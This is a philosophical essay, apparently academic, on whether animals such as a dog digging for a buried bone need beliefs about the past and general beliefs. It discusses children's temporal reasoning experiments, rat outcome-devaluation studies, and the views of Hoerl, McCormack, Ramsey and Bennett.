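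Hoerl and McCormack explain the same movements without assuming that any of the animals thinks about the next day. A call probably sounds closer when the male is facing the listener, and the listener may be unable to tell a distant male calling towards it from a nearby one calling away. The listener therefore represents the male as being at a certain distance and keeps that representation overnight. Females move towards him if he seems far away, and subordinate males move off if he seems near. The male only has to keep representing a distant place as a good one to visit. This explanation can be tested, because if listeners respond only to apparent distance, playing a recorded call more quietly should have the same effect as turning the loudspeaker away.

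In another study, ravens chose between a small piece of food they could have at once and a tool that would get them a larger reward. They chose the food more often when they had to wait 15 minutes to use the tool. Hoerl and McCormack point out that the ravens in the no-delay condition had just walked past the apparatus, which was therefore closer in space as well as time. Even if the delay mattered, the birds could have learned about it only from earlier trials. Those trials may have taught them to value the tool less, without leading them to think about a time 15 minutes ahead.

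### Why the state lasts as long as it should

One objection is that these explanations take for granted that the state persists. Two other commentators, Pan and Carruthers, raised it about hummingbirds, which time their returns to a flower to match how fast its nectar refills. Hoerl and McCormack suppose that a bird has something like a timer that starts when it feeds. Some states of the timer cause the bird to represent the flower as empty, and others as full. Pan and Carruthers replied that they had "no idea" how this was supposed to happen.

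Hoerl and McCormack answer that "how does it happen?" can be two different questions. One is about the mechanism by which the animal comes to have the representation when it acts. The dog has kept a representation it already had. The hummingbird has the representation because its timer has reached a state that the bird associates with a full flower.

The sensitivity question is why the representation keeps matching the world. Why does the dog's state last about as long as buried bones do, instead of vanishing as soon as the bone is out of sight? Hoerl and McCormack accept that they have to explain this, but they argue that their opponents have something to explain too. Anyone who says the dog believes buried bones stay put has to explain how it came to have a belief that fits how bones behave. Pan and Carruthers suggest that the hummingbird represents the flower as taking between 10 and 20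 clicks of its timer to refill. The bird could have learned this only by visiting the flower at different intervals, and those same visits could have set up the association between the timer and a full flower.

The richer explanation also needs persistence, because the animal's belief that it buried a bone on Monday has to last until Wednesday, and so does the general belief. The need for persistence is therefore not a weakness of the thinner explanation alone.

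The two explanations still differ in what has to be sensitive to how the world changes. In the richer explanation, the dog can safely keep the belief "I buried a bone here" for life, and only its general belief about bones has to fit how bones behave. In the thinner one, the length of time the present-tensed state lasts has to fit how bones behave. This favours the thinner explanation for bones, because a state that lasts until something changes it will usually be right about an object that stays where it is. Such a state will often be wrong about nectar, so the observer has to say how experience adjusts the timing. Hoerl and McCormack are right that both explanations have equally much to explain as long as the animal has had the relevant experience. The thinner explanation has more to explain if an animal gets the timing right in a situation unlike any it has met, because no earlier experience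 has adjusted its timer for that situation.

### Thinking about a bone that is out of sight

An undercutting explanation also requires the dog to represent a bone it can't see. Some philosophers' views imply that a creature unable to think about the past couldn't do this, at least for one particular bone. *Singular thought without temporal representation?* (Hoerl, 2024) examines the assumption behind these views, which Hoerl calls the Temporal Reasoning Condition. Singular thought is thought about one particular thing rather than about whatever fits a description. According to the condition, a creature can have a singular thought about an absent object on the basis of memory only if it can think of the object as something it encountered in the past.

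Hoerl finds a likely example in Schopenhauer, who thought that animals live only in the present and that only what is in front of them can move them to act. On his view, past experience could affect how one of his poodles reacted when a familiar person came back into view, but the poodle couldn't think about that person while the person was away. Hoerl suggests that Schopenhauer was relying on the Temporal Reasoning Condition when he moved from the claim that animals can't think about the past to the claim that they can't think about what is out of sight.

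Hoerl assumes for the sake of argument that animals can't think about the past, but gives tentative reasons for rejecting the second claim. Someone might remember a teacher called Ms Patel and wonder whether she is still at the school. The person relies on memory to know whom the thought is about, but the thought itself is about where Ms Patel is now. Hoerl also draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who gave an important role to the ability to recognise a particular individual and noted that most organisms can recognise at least some members of their own species. If this ability is enough to fix which individual a thought is about, an animal could think about an absent companion without thinking that the two had met.

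The original dog doesn't need singular thought to dig, because the thought "there is a bone here" is enough. But a dog that ignores other bones and searches for one in particular might need it. If the Temporal Reasoning Condition were true, an observer who credited this dog with a thought about that particular bone would also have to credit it with the ability to think about the past, and the undercutting explanation would fail at the second step. If Hoerl is right, the observer can credit the dog with that thought without crediting it with the ability to think about the past.

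### Behaviour that would resist replacement

In his 2008 paper, Hoerl also describes a limit of undercutting explanations. They depend on regularities the animal has already met, such as how long a food lasts or which event usually follows which. Timers and learned routines can adapt to these, but not to a sequence of events that is new to the animal. The psychologist Thomas Zentall makes the related point that demonstrating mental time travel in animals requires asking them an unexpected question.

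Hoerl's example of a new sequence comes from the psychologist Cristina Atance, who gave children an ant costume in two parts, a body and a head with large antennae. A child who puts the head on first can't get the body over the antennae. The child is unlikely to already have a routine for dressing as an ant, so she has to work out which part goes on first.

Hoerl proposes that thinking about past and future requires an understanding of causal relationships like this one, in which the outcome depends on the order of events. The ability to form a mental picture of an event doesn't explain how someone can think about the future. A diner waiting for her starter while the people at the next table eat dessert may imagine that she is eating dessert now, or she may look ahead to the dessert she will eat later, and the mental picture could be the same in both cases.

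Hoerl suggests that the later dessert differs from the imaginary one in being causally connected to the present, by way of the starter and the main course. The child with the costume understands the same kind of connection. She sees how she could come to be wearing the costume, and that she isn't wearing it yet because two things have to happen first, in the right order. This lets her distinguish what will happen from what is merely possible.

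The order of past events matters because a later event can undo the effects of an earlier one. To work out how things are now from two past events, an animal or child has to consider which came second. An animal that learns about the events as they happen can avoid this by updating its model of the world after each one. A good test therefore has to prevent the animal or child from learning about the events one at a time in the order they happened.

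### Children and the order of past events

*Young children's reasoning about the order of past events* (McCormack and Hoerl, 2007) describes a test like this that Povinelli and colleagues devised in 1999. A child played two games. During the first, an experimenter secretly put a toy in a box behind the child, and during the second, the experimenter moved it to another box. The child then watched videotapes of both games, with the hiding now visible in the background, and had to say where the toy was. Half the time, the child saw the tape of the second game first. A child who simply updated her beliefs while watching the tapes in that order would choose the wrong box. Children under five could not use the order of the games to find the toy, even when the experimenters prompted them to consider it.

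McCormack and Hoerl had already tried a version without videotape in *Children's reasoning about the causal significance of the temporal order of events* (2005). They showed children a box with two buttons, one of which delivered a toy car to a window and the other a marble. Each new toy pushed out the one before. Of two dolls, Sally and Katy, Sally always went first. The dolls pressed one button each behind a screen. The children then saw which doll was standing by which button and had to say which toy was in the window. Four-year-olds failed, while five-year-olds succeeded in some versions, at least when they had cues to attend to the order. Three-year-olds succeeded in a simplified version where they could watch the dolls press the buttons but couldn't see the result.

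The younger children might have failed because they had too much to remember, so McCormack and Hoerl used a doll's house and a hairbrush for the 2007 study. Two dolls, John and Peter, did several things in the house, with John always going first, and then went into the bathroom to brush their hair. The experimenter closed the door and told the child that John had put the brush in one of two cupboards, and that Peter had then taken it out, used it and put it in the other. When the dolls came out, the child had to say which doll had brushed his hair first and which last. All the children answered correctly. The experimenter then turned over two photographs at the same moment, showing beside each doll the cupboard he had used, and asked where the brush was now.

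| Experiment | Children | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 four-year-olds | 62% |
| 1 | 27 five-year-olds | 81% |
| 2, modified task | 28 four-year-olds | 54% |
| 3, modified task | 26 four-year-olds | 50% |

A child who guesses between two cupboards will be right half the time. The five-year-olds did reliably better than that, and the four-year-olds did not. In a fourth experiment, three-year-olds succeeded when they could see the object go into one place and then the other.

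The first experiment alone is weak evidence of a difference between the age groups. If four- and five-year-olds were equally good at the task, a gap at least this large would appear more than one time in ten with groups of this size. The other two experiments strengthen the case. Across all three, about 46 of the 83 four-year-olds (55%) were correct, although the task varied slightly. The children in the first experiment had just stated the order correctly, so forgetting it is unlikely to explain the four-year-olds' results. They seem to have known which doll went last but been unable to use this to find the brush.

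It is less clear what the five-year-olds' success shows, because the experimenter told the story in order. A child could have updated as she listened, first representing the brush as in John's cupboard and then as in Peter's. When the photographs appeared, she only had to look at the one beside Peter. If she could think of a cupboard as Peter's without thinking about what he had done earlier, she could have passed by updating alone. The same shortcut may work for Sally and Katy. It doesn't work for the videotapes, because the children knew nothing about either hiding place until they watched the tapes. Success with the tapes in reverse order is therefore better evidence of thought about the past, but failure is harder to interpret, since young children may not understand how videotapes relate to real events.

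Much younger children know something about causes and time. In *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023), toddlers saw two actions and an effect, and preferred to repeat an action that had come before the effect. In an experiment with 50 toddlers, both actions came before the effect, and the toddlers mostly repeated the later one, so they weren't just copying the first action they saw. But a toddler who watches an effect follow an action can connect the two as they happen, and can later act on that connection without thinking back to their order. Lohse et al. (2015) similarly distinguish updating, which works only in the present situation and on what the child can perceive there, from temporal-causal reasoning, which can use information about the order of past or future events.

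In an animal version of the videotape task, the animal would have to discover traces of two past events together, or in the wrong order, and the experimenter would then observe where it searched. The experimenter would have to rely on the first trial, because over several trials the animal could learn to go to whichever place had a certain mark beside it, which would again allow an undercutting explanation. McCormack and Hoerl gave each child only one example of the hidden sequence for the same reason.

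### Thinking about one burial in particular

Even an animal that passed such a test might not be thinking about any particular past event. Bacharach (2024), in *Transient Particulars*, argues that guiding action never requires singular thought about an event. He contrasts singular thoughts with existential ones, which are true if there was some event of the right kind. He starts from Campbell's example of a hibernating animal that knows autumn has arrived. The animal has the same thought every year, made true each time by a different autumn, but it has no use for distinguishing one autumn from another.

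Bacharach considers two ways information about the past can help someone act: as evidence of what usually happens, or as information about a cause whose effects are still present. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle argues that memories of particular episodes are useful as evidence because we can revisit them and notice something whose importance we missed at the time. Bacharach agrees, but thinks this depends on how much detail the memory contains, so an equally detailed memory that some event of that kind occurred would support the same conclusions.

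He says the same about causes. A child working out which toy is in the window needs to know what kinds of thing happened and in what order, and could use the same reasoning about another pair of button presses or an imaginary pair. Someone can also reason about an event that has happened only once without having a singular thought about it. A person looking for an old document who learns that it was in a village when a fire destroyed the place has a reason to give up the search. This decision depends only on there having been a fire of that kind in that village while the document was there.

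An animal can meet the same object more than once, but never the same event. A young animal may need to find its own mother rather than any adult like her, which gives it a use for thoughts about one individual.

Bacharach thinks singular thoughts about the past have their use in social life. People resent, apologise for and forgive particular acts, and they enjoy talking about things they did together. He gives the example of an eight-year-old and her mother discussing a bicycle ride, where each has to understand that the other means that particular ride. Hoerl and McCormack also doubt that animals have any use for the idea of an unrepeatable event, and they suspect that children learn to think about other times by talking about them with other people.

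Bacharach limits his claim to practical goals, such as finding food and avoiding danger, that we can describe without assuming a human interest in the past. A detective needs to know whether a witness saw this stabbing or a similar one, but only because people already care about particular crimes. Bacharach also allows that animals might have singular thoughts that don't affect their behaviour. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that perception by its nature represents particular things, and one could argue that memories inherit this from perception.

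His argument allows for existential beliefs about the past. He is willing to credit scrub-jays, which store food and recover it later, with the information that a certain kind of event happened a certain time ago. Hoerl and McCormack would not. If the dog believes "I buried a bone here", it could believe that it buried a bone here at some time, or that it performed the particular burial that took place on Monday. To find a bone, the dog would need at most the first belief.

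## Trying to explain the behaviour without a general belief

In the richer explanation, the dog infers "there is a bone here" from "I buried a bone here" using the general belief that buried bones stay put. But it may simply have a habit of thought, so that whenever it believes it buried a bone somewhere, it comes to believe that a bone is there now, without believing anything about buried bones in general.

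A dog could also have a cruder habit, such as digging whenever it smells freshly turned earth. The smell would then trigger the digging directly, and the dog wouldn't need to represent a bone. An observer could test for this by making the dog dislike bones. If it digs purely out of habit, it should start digging just as readily as before.

### General belief as a habit

Frank Ramsey thought that general belief in humans is also largely a matter of habit. In a 1929 essay, published posthumously in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), he divides the belief that all men are mortal into the general statement and "a habit of singular belief". This is the habit of believing, of each man one encounters, that he is mortal.

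Ramsey contrasts "All men are mortal" with "Everyone in Cambridge voted". The sentence about Cambridge is a long conjunction, which we could in principle replace with a list: this person voted, that person voted, and so on. Nobody could write out such a list for all men, or would have any use for it. Ramsey compares an ordinary belief to a map of the space around us, by which we steer. If the map went on to infinity, we could no longer take it in or steer by it. He concludes that "All men are mortal" expresses a rule for making judgments, of the form "If I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G", rather than a judgment itself.

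A rule of this kind is neither true nor false, but people can still disagree by following different rules. *Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) explains that if one person regards every F as a G and another regards every F as a non-G, the next F can prove one of them right.

Armstrong's *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) also treats general beliefs as dispositions. On his view, someone who believes that arsenic is poisonous is disposed to move from one particular belief, that this powder is arsenic, to another, that it is poisonous. Unlike Ramsey's analysis, this account doesn't require a general statement, so it can apply to a dog as easily as to a person.

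Habits and dispositions may not be quite the same. Morelli (2025), in *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy*, argues that Ramsey took mental habits to be rules or methods of thought, and dispositions to be the tendencies these habits produce. Ramsey also counted instincts as habits, so on his view a dog could have a habit of treating buried bones as still there without having learned it from experience with bones.

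### Whether the habit replaces the belief

If Ramsey or Armstrong is right, an observer who explains the digging by a habit of moving from "I buried a bone here" to "there is a bone here" is still attributing the general belief, because having that habit is having the belief, or at least the part of it that doesn't need words. The explanation leaves out only a further state with the content "buried bones stay put", and on Ramsey's view people don't have such a state either.

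The undercutting explanation is different because the dog makes no transition between beliefs. A state lasts, as almost any state of the dog might, and its persistence isn't a disposition concerning buried bones. It would start to look like one if the dog's states about buried bones lasted for weeks while its states about bones on the open lawn faded within an hour. The dog would then be treating buried bones as things that stay put, and Armstrong's account might apply.

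In Ramsey's 1927 example, a chicken avoids a kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them. Ramsey suggests that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p is true might count as a belief that p. He doesn't mean to belittle this kind of belief, but he sets it aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words or other symbols.

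Applying this criterion to the dog is problematic because the content of the belief depends on how many actions the observer includes. Wednesday's dig is useful if a particular fact holds, that there is a bone under this bush. The dog's policy of digging wherever it has buried something is useful only if a general fact holds, that buried bones mostly stay put. An observer could therefore switch from attributing a particular belief to attributing a general one just by considering more digs together, without any change in the dog.

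A better way to look for something beyond a habit is to ask what a general belief lets someone do besides move from F to G. Ramsey notes that a person may consider whether all men are mortal and not believe it because it is unproven. The idea of the general statement arises, he says, the person considers the evidence, and the idea falls away again. An animal that only has or lacks the habit can't do this, because it has no way to consider a generalization it doesn't already follow.

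Chains of inference are weaker evidence of a general belief than reasoning backwards. If a dog has one habit that takes it from F to G and another that takes it from G to H, it will get from F to H without any general thought. Reasoning backwards, someone who believes that buried bones stay put but finds no bone can conclude that this is probably the wrong spot. A dog that only had the habit of expecting a bone where it had buried one would need another habit to reach that conclusion. If the dog used the same information in many such ways, Bennett's unification rule would favour attributing one general belief over a collection of habits.

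Some philosophers set a stricter standard. According to Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, someone whose information is conceptual can separate its elements, recombine them freely and use them in other contexts. They can also generalize and draw inferences that depend on words like "all" and "some". By this standard, a dog that could think "buried bones stay put" should also be able to think about buried shoes, and about bones that don't stay put.

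### Beliefs about means to ends

Bennett makes every other attribution rest on beliefs about means to ends, so it matters whether those beliefs are general. If they always were, every animal with beliefs would have general ones, and the outcome of this step of the test would be settled in advance.

A rat that is about to press a lever needs to believe only that pressing it now will bring food, not that pressing it brings food in general. The next day, it can form another belief about another press. An observer can explain why the rat keeps forming such beliefs by describing how it learned, without supposing that it believes anything about presses in general.

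The rat can believe that pressing works without having any idea why, so we can't argue that it must have a general belief about why. Bennett rejects a similar argument about an animal whose call makes its companions hide. The argument assumes that anyone who believes that a means leads to an end must also believe something about why it does, which he calls absurd. For centuries, most human beliefs about means to ends have rested only on past success, so other animals can also manage without knowing why a means works.

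The rat must still keep something from its training until the next time it sees the lever. It might keep memories of particular presses or a general belief about pressing. Or it might keep only a link that produces a new expectation of food whenever it is about to press. On Armstrong's account, this link may be a general belief, provided it takes the rat from one belief to another. The rat's belief about this press then comes from something general, but the rat doesn't need to represent the generalization.

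The range of means an animal can use is also relevant. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, Papineau (2001) argues that animals will use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach some end, whereas humans can learn a new means by observation. Suppose a rat that had never pressed a lever watched another rat press one for food and then pressed it too. It would have used what happened when the other rat pressed the lever to predict what would happen when it did so itself. A link created by the rat's own rewards couldn't explain this, although an experimenter would first have to rule out that the sight of the other rat had merely drawn it to the lever.

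Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, reports that many animals take the shortest route to food across ground they have never covered before. This seems to count against Papineau, but whether the animals are using a new means depends on how we describe it, since they are following a new path by walking towards a remembered place, which they have done before.

### Making the food unattractive

Outcome devaluation is a standard test of whether an action depends on a representation of its result. Psychologists train an animal to do something for food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal still does it when no food is available.

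*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports the classic experiment, which used hungry rats and had three stages.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind, which didn't depend on pressing.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters gave the rats one of the two foods and then an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, and others the food they had received for free.
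3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

An invented calculation shows why a pure habit predicts no such difference. Let Q be the strength of the habit, and suppose that each press moves Q a tenth of the way towards r, the reward that follows:

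Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

If each pellet is worth 1, Q will be almost exactly 1 after 100 rewarded presses. The rat doesn't press during the second stage, so Q stays the same. In the test r is 0, so each press reduces Q by a tenth of its current value, and after ten presses Q is about 0.35. The calculation is the same for both groups because it doesn't depend on what the rat now thinks of the pellets.

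Now suppose pressing depends on the probability that a press will bring a pellet, multiplied by the pellet's current value. If the rat expects a pellet from every press, the product before the illness is 1 × 1 = 1. If the illness has reduced the value to zero, the product at the start of the test is 1 × 0 = 0, and the rat has no reason to press even once. If the aversion were only partial, or if habit also drove some of the pressing, the rat would still press, but less than before.

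The test must be run without food. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat acting only from habit would press, get a pellet it now found disgusting, and then press less. Its behaviour would soon look like that of a rat that had anticipated the pellet.

The experiment is strong evidence that the rat's pressing depends on some representation of the food, but much weaker evidence of a general belief. The rat could stop pressing because it expects this press to bring a certain food and doesn't want that food. Its response is somewhat general, since it has never encountered the pellets it would now be earning, but it may simply dislike a taste it remembers, which doesn't require thinking that all pellets with that taste are bad.

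Later experiments make a general belief about illness look even less likely. Carruthers describes work by Dickinson and his colleagues in which rats became ill shortly after eating one of two foods. The rats later avoided the action that had produced this food, but only if they had encountered the food again in the meantime. A rat that believed "this food made me ill" and "food that made me ill will do so again" should have changed its behaviour without tasting the food again. The rats apparently learned that they no longer liked the food only when they encountered it again.

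Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated the finding that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on unrewarded pressing unless they have already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. Rats also don't press more when they become hungrier, unless they have eaten the food when hungry. They seem to learn each food's value separately for each state, as we would expect if they had no general belief that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

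### The effect of long training

A rat can press a lever because it expects food or merely out of habit, depending on how much practice it has had. In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that making the food unattractive (devaluation) reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in rats that had earned 500.

Long training doesn't always turn an action into a habit. In 2010 Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats to perform two actions that earned different foods. The rats remained sensitive to devaluation after training long enough to produce a habit in rats with only one action. Observers therefore can't assume that an action has become a habit just because an animal has performed it hundreds of times.

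People change in the same way with practice. In an example Morelli recounts, Ramsey was going to the Union Library in Cambridge and turned towards Bridge Street without having to think about where the library was. Ramsey said that forming a habit "telescopes" thought, so that a situation comes to produce an action without the judgment that used to link them. He didn't conclude that the action was unintelligent, or that he no longer believed the library was on Bridge Street.

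This limits what an observer can infer from a failed devaluation test. A rat that keeps pressing may never have represented the food, or it may know what the lever produces even though this knowledge no longer controls its pressing. The observer could distinguish these possibilities by giving the rat something new to do for the same food, or by testing it earlier in training. The same problem arises with a dog that has dug under the same bush every day for a year, since it may be digging out of habit, whatever it believes about buried bones.

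### The belief and desire criteria

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for deciding whether an animal's action comes from a belief and a desire. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). Experimenters test for the desire with outcome devaluation, and for the belief by changing how much the outcome depends on the action.

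A common measure of this dependence is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 20% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that one also arrives in 20% of the seconds without a press, the difference falls to zero. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

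Rats press less as the causal connection between pressing and food weakens, which suggests that they are sensitive to more than how often food follows a press. When a signal such as a sound accompanies outcomes that occur without the action, both rats and humans mistakenly go on acting as though their action produced the outcome.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food bowl moved away as they approached and came closer as they backed off. The chicks kept running after the food and did not learn to walk away from it. Their running seems not to have depended on a belief about what it would achieve. But they may have had such a belief and been very slow to give it up, since approaching food has worked for nearly all chicks. Failing the criterion is therefore weaker evidence against a belief than passing it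 is for one.

Carruthers accepts that the rats reason about means and ends. He objects to the further claim that only animals with these abilities have beliefs and desires, because it assumes that all other behaviour is either innate or conditioned. Desert ants find their way home by continually combining the direction and distance they have travelled, which is neither a fixed movement nor a conditioned one. When two feeders throw food to a flock of ducks, one twice as fast as the other, the ducks divide themselves between the feeders in the same ratio within a minute. By then many have had no food, and very few have had food from both feeders.

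These are good reasons not to treat the criteria as a definition of having a mind, but they don't help to establish general beliefs. The ant needs a representation of where its nest is now, and each duck needs an estimate of how much food is arriving at two particular places.

A more serious objection is that a rat might pass both tests without thinking that pressing causes anything. It could have learned to associate pressing with pellets, so that being about to press brings the pellets to mind, and their current value encourages or discourages it. Such a rat would stop pressing after devaluation. Its association might also weaken when free pellets arrive, if the surroundings came to predict food as reliably as pressing did. Passing both tests shows that the rat connects its action with an outcome, but it doesn't settle whether the content of that connection is causal, let alone general.

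### Carrying a lesson over to a new case

The dog's supposed belief is about buried bones in general, so a more direct test would change what an animal expects of a kind of thing without giving it new experience of the particular one it is tested on. For example, an experimenter could let a dog bury a bone in one garden and then let it discover, in another garden, that bones of the same sort disappear soon after burial. If the dog no longer looked for its bone in the first garden, its experience with some bones would have changed what it expected of another.

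Carruthers describes an experiment in which rats explored a maze and found food both in a small dark room and in a large white one. The next day, the experimenters fed them in a different large white room and shocked them in a different small dark one. When the rats returned to the maze a day later, they went straight to the white room and avoided the dark one, although nothing bad had happened to them there.

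Carruthers thinks the rats learned that they might get a shock in dark rooms and updated their mental map of the maze accordingly. This is better evidence of generality than outcome devaluation, because the rats applied what they had learned in one room to a room they remembered from elsewhere. It also fits Ramsey's rule well, because a rat that represents a room as small and dark expects a shock there.

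But fear of small dark places would be enough to produce this rule. If the shock taught the rat to fear smallness and darkness, the rat would feel that fear on thinking of any room with those features, just as an animal that has learned to respond to one tone will often respond to similar ones. The rat would treat small dark rooms alike without having a belief that was true or false of all of them. To attribute a general belief, an observer would have to find out whether the rat could use what it had learned in other ways, for example by making a dangerous room lighter, or by inferring from a shock in an unseen room that the room was probably dark.

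### The dispute over causal reasoning in rats

In an experiment that Blaisdell and colleagues published in 2006, rats seemed to make a more demanding inference. The rats learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and at other times by food. If they treated the light as a common cause of both, then hearing the tone would give them reason to think that the light had occurred and that food was coming.

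The experimenters then introduced a lever that was new to the rats. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Other rats heard the tone regardless of what they did. A rat that had just caused the tone itself had no reason to think the light had caused it, and so no reason to expect food. Consistent with this reasoning, rats that had produced the tone poked their noses into the food slot less often than rats that had only heard it.

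A simple link from tone to food can't explain this, because the tone is the same in both cases. The rat would have to take into account what caused the tone. Blaisdell and colleagues therefore interpreted the result as evidence of causal reasoning.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey offered a simpler explanation in 2009. A rat can't press a lever and have its nose in the food slot at the same time, so pressing competes with looking for food. The rats that produced the tone had been pressing the lever just before they heard it, so they might have searched less because they were busy with the lever, whatever they believed about the light.

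Blaisdell and colleagues' rats had also learned that a noise was followed directly by food. When pressing the lever produced the noise, the rats searched for food about as often as when they merely heard it. If pressing always got in the way of searching, they should have searched less when they pressed. But the noise may have been a stronger signal than the tone, which was connected with food only through the light, and a strong enough signal might overcome the competition between pressing and searching. A more decisive comparison would use a tone and a noise that made rats search equally often when they merely heard them, and that took the same amount of lever pressing to produce.

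Even on the causal interpretation, the rats' inference could be about particular events: this tone came from the lever, so the light didn't produce it, so no food is coming. What they had learned about lights and tones would be general in that it applied to new occasions, as Armstrong's dispositions do, but the test used the same light and tone as the training. It tested whether rats distinguish causing an event from observing it, and a rat could do that without a belief about all lights of a certain kind.

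## Finding out whether there are two beliefs or one

Suppose an observer tries to explain the dog's digging without the belief "I buried a bone here", then without the belief "buried bones stay put", and fails both times. The dog may still have only one belief, because these two sentences of our language might describe a single state of the dog.

### Bennett's argument from 1964

The general belief may look like the harder of the two to attribute to a dog. But as Hoerl explains, Bennett thought the real difficulty was in saying what makes them two. His argument has four premises:

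1. The belief about the burial affects what the dog does only in combination with the general belief.
2. The general belief affects what the dog does only in combination with the belief about the burial.
3. Two beliefs are distinct only if they have different roles in the dog's mental life.
4. Beliefs that affect behaviour only in combination don't have different roles.

If all four are true, nothing makes these two beliefs rather than one.

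The fourth premise is too strong. Bennett himself holds that a belief explains behaviour only in combination with a desire, and a desire only in combination with a belief. Yet nobody concludes that wanting a bone and thinking there is one under the bush are the same state. We can tell them apart because each can also combine with other states. A dog that wants a bone will dig wherever it thinks there is one, and a dog that thinks there is a bone under the bush may leave it there if it wants to sleep. The premise is plausible only for two states that always combine with each other and never with anything else.

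Bennett also argued that a creature can't have either kind of belief without the other. In a passage from *Rationality* that Dennett quotes, Bennett says what the two have in common is that once a creature can make dated and universal statements, we can ask whether its acts are appropriate to something other than its present surroundings. In Dennett's account, Bennett's imaginary bees must be able to object that another bee has given a bad reason for a claim, and a bee could do this only if it understood that a good form of reasoning always holds.

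The dog illustrates half of this mutual dependence. Believing that it buried a bone on Monday gives it no reason to dig on Wednesday unless it also believes something about what happens to buried bones. The other half, that general beliefs need beliefs about the past, is less secure. "Buried bones stay put" connects an earlier burial with where the bone is later, so the dog needs a belief about a burial to use it. But "bones smell of meat" could combine with the belief that there is a bone in this box and lead the dog to sniff at the box. That general belief also needs a second belief, but one about the present. So joint manifestation alone doesn't show that every general belief requires a belief about the past.

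Speech would separate the two beliefs, but not if it were limited to the speaker's present situation. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett recalls the Describer, an imaginary creature from his 1964 book who quickly and efficiently describes whatever is in front of him but can't talk about the past or about things in general. Bennett thinks that the chimpanzees to whom researchers taught artificial languages are in much the same position, since their sentences describe their immediate surroundings or call for immediate action. He also considers an animal without language whose gestures or grimaces seem to mean "There you go again!", but he rejects this kind of evidence because the interpretation depends too much on how the observer feels about animals.

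### Bennett's reply and Smith's answer

In *Linguistic Behaviour*, Bennett answered his own argument as the comparison with belief and desire would suggest. According to Hoerl, he proposed that an animal's behaviour might justify attributing two beliefs if the same past-directed belief produced different behaviour when combined with different general beliefs, or if the same general belief did so when combined with different past-directed ones.

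For example, a dog that believes it buried a bone under a bush on Monday might also believe that buried bones stay put, that they soften after a few days, and that other dogs steal bones they have seen someone bury. It might dig under the bush when hungry, wait until Thursday if its teeth hurt, and move the bone if another dog was watching. The belief about Monday would then have contributed to three kinds of behaviour, combining with a different general belief each time. If the dog had buried other bones elsewhere, each general belief would also combine with several beliefs about particular bones.

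Smith replied that undercutting explanations still work when the animal behaves in all these ways. Hoerl assumes without argument that Smith is right. For the dog, the reply would be that Monday's burial left it with several present-tensed states instead of one. It represents a bone under the bush and the place as unsafe, and an internal timer will eventually cause it to represent the bone as soft. Each state leads to its own behaviour, and none of them is about Monday.

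Suppose the dog has buried six bones. The richer explanation requires it to store ten beliefs, six about the burials and four general ones that apply to every bone. The undercutting explanation requires up to twenty-four present-tensed states, four for each bone. Bennett's unification rule therefore seems to favour the richer explanation, which requires fewer states.

But before the dog in the richer explanation can act, it has to use its beliefs about the burial and about bones in general to conclude that this bone is soft now. It may therefore end up with the same twenty-four states as well as the ten beliefs. The richer explanation gives the dog less to keep and learn, but not obviously fewer thoughts.

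Smith's answer works if the dog had all its general beliefs, or equivalent habits, before it buried the bone. It could then draw every conclusion on Monday, or set a timer for it, and retain nothing about the burial. An observer who sees only what the dog does later in the week can't tell whether it kept its belief about the burial separate from its general beliefs or kept only the conclusions. Two beliefs would show up as a variety of combinations, as Bennett said, but Smith was right that such variety doesn't require two beliefs. By 1986 Bennett thought he had given up his original argument too quickly, but neither that argument nor Smith's defence of it covers a case where only one of the two beliefs changes.

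A similar problem arises when an observer credits an animal with thoughts about another animal's mind. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, imagines an animal called Agent who does something because it will make another animal, Patience, behave in a way that suits him. Agent may believe that his action will put Patience in a mental state, and that this state will make her behave that way. Or he may have learned only that when he does this, she does that. The simpler explanation leaves out the mental state, much as an undercutting explanation leaves out the burial.

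Bennett says we are fully entitled to attribute both beliefs to Agent only if we have evidence that Agent has had opportunities to learn that each is true. He also rejects the old idea that an animal can demonstrate insight by doing something radically unprecedented. He says that if nothing in the animal's experience connected the action with the result, its success would be lucky or miraculous.

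However, an animal can learn the parts of a connection on separate occasions. If Agent learned one day what his action does to Patience, and another day what she does in that state, he could put the two together without ever having seen the whole sequence. The dog's two beliefs can also come from separate experiences, and their order matters to the dispute with Smith. If the dog learns the generalization after burying the bone, it can't have used the generalization on the day of the burial.

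### Evans's test for separate states

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans set out a general test for whether states are separate, although he was writing about people who understand a language. He imagined a tiny language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. For example, every sentence with the name *a* is about John, and every sentence with the predicate *F* means that someone is bald.

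We can describe a speaker's knowledge of this language in two ways. One description has 100 entries, one for the meaning of each sentence. The other has 20 entries, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Both give the correct meaning for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 fits both equally well. Similarly, a dog that digs in all the right places fits both explanations of its digging.

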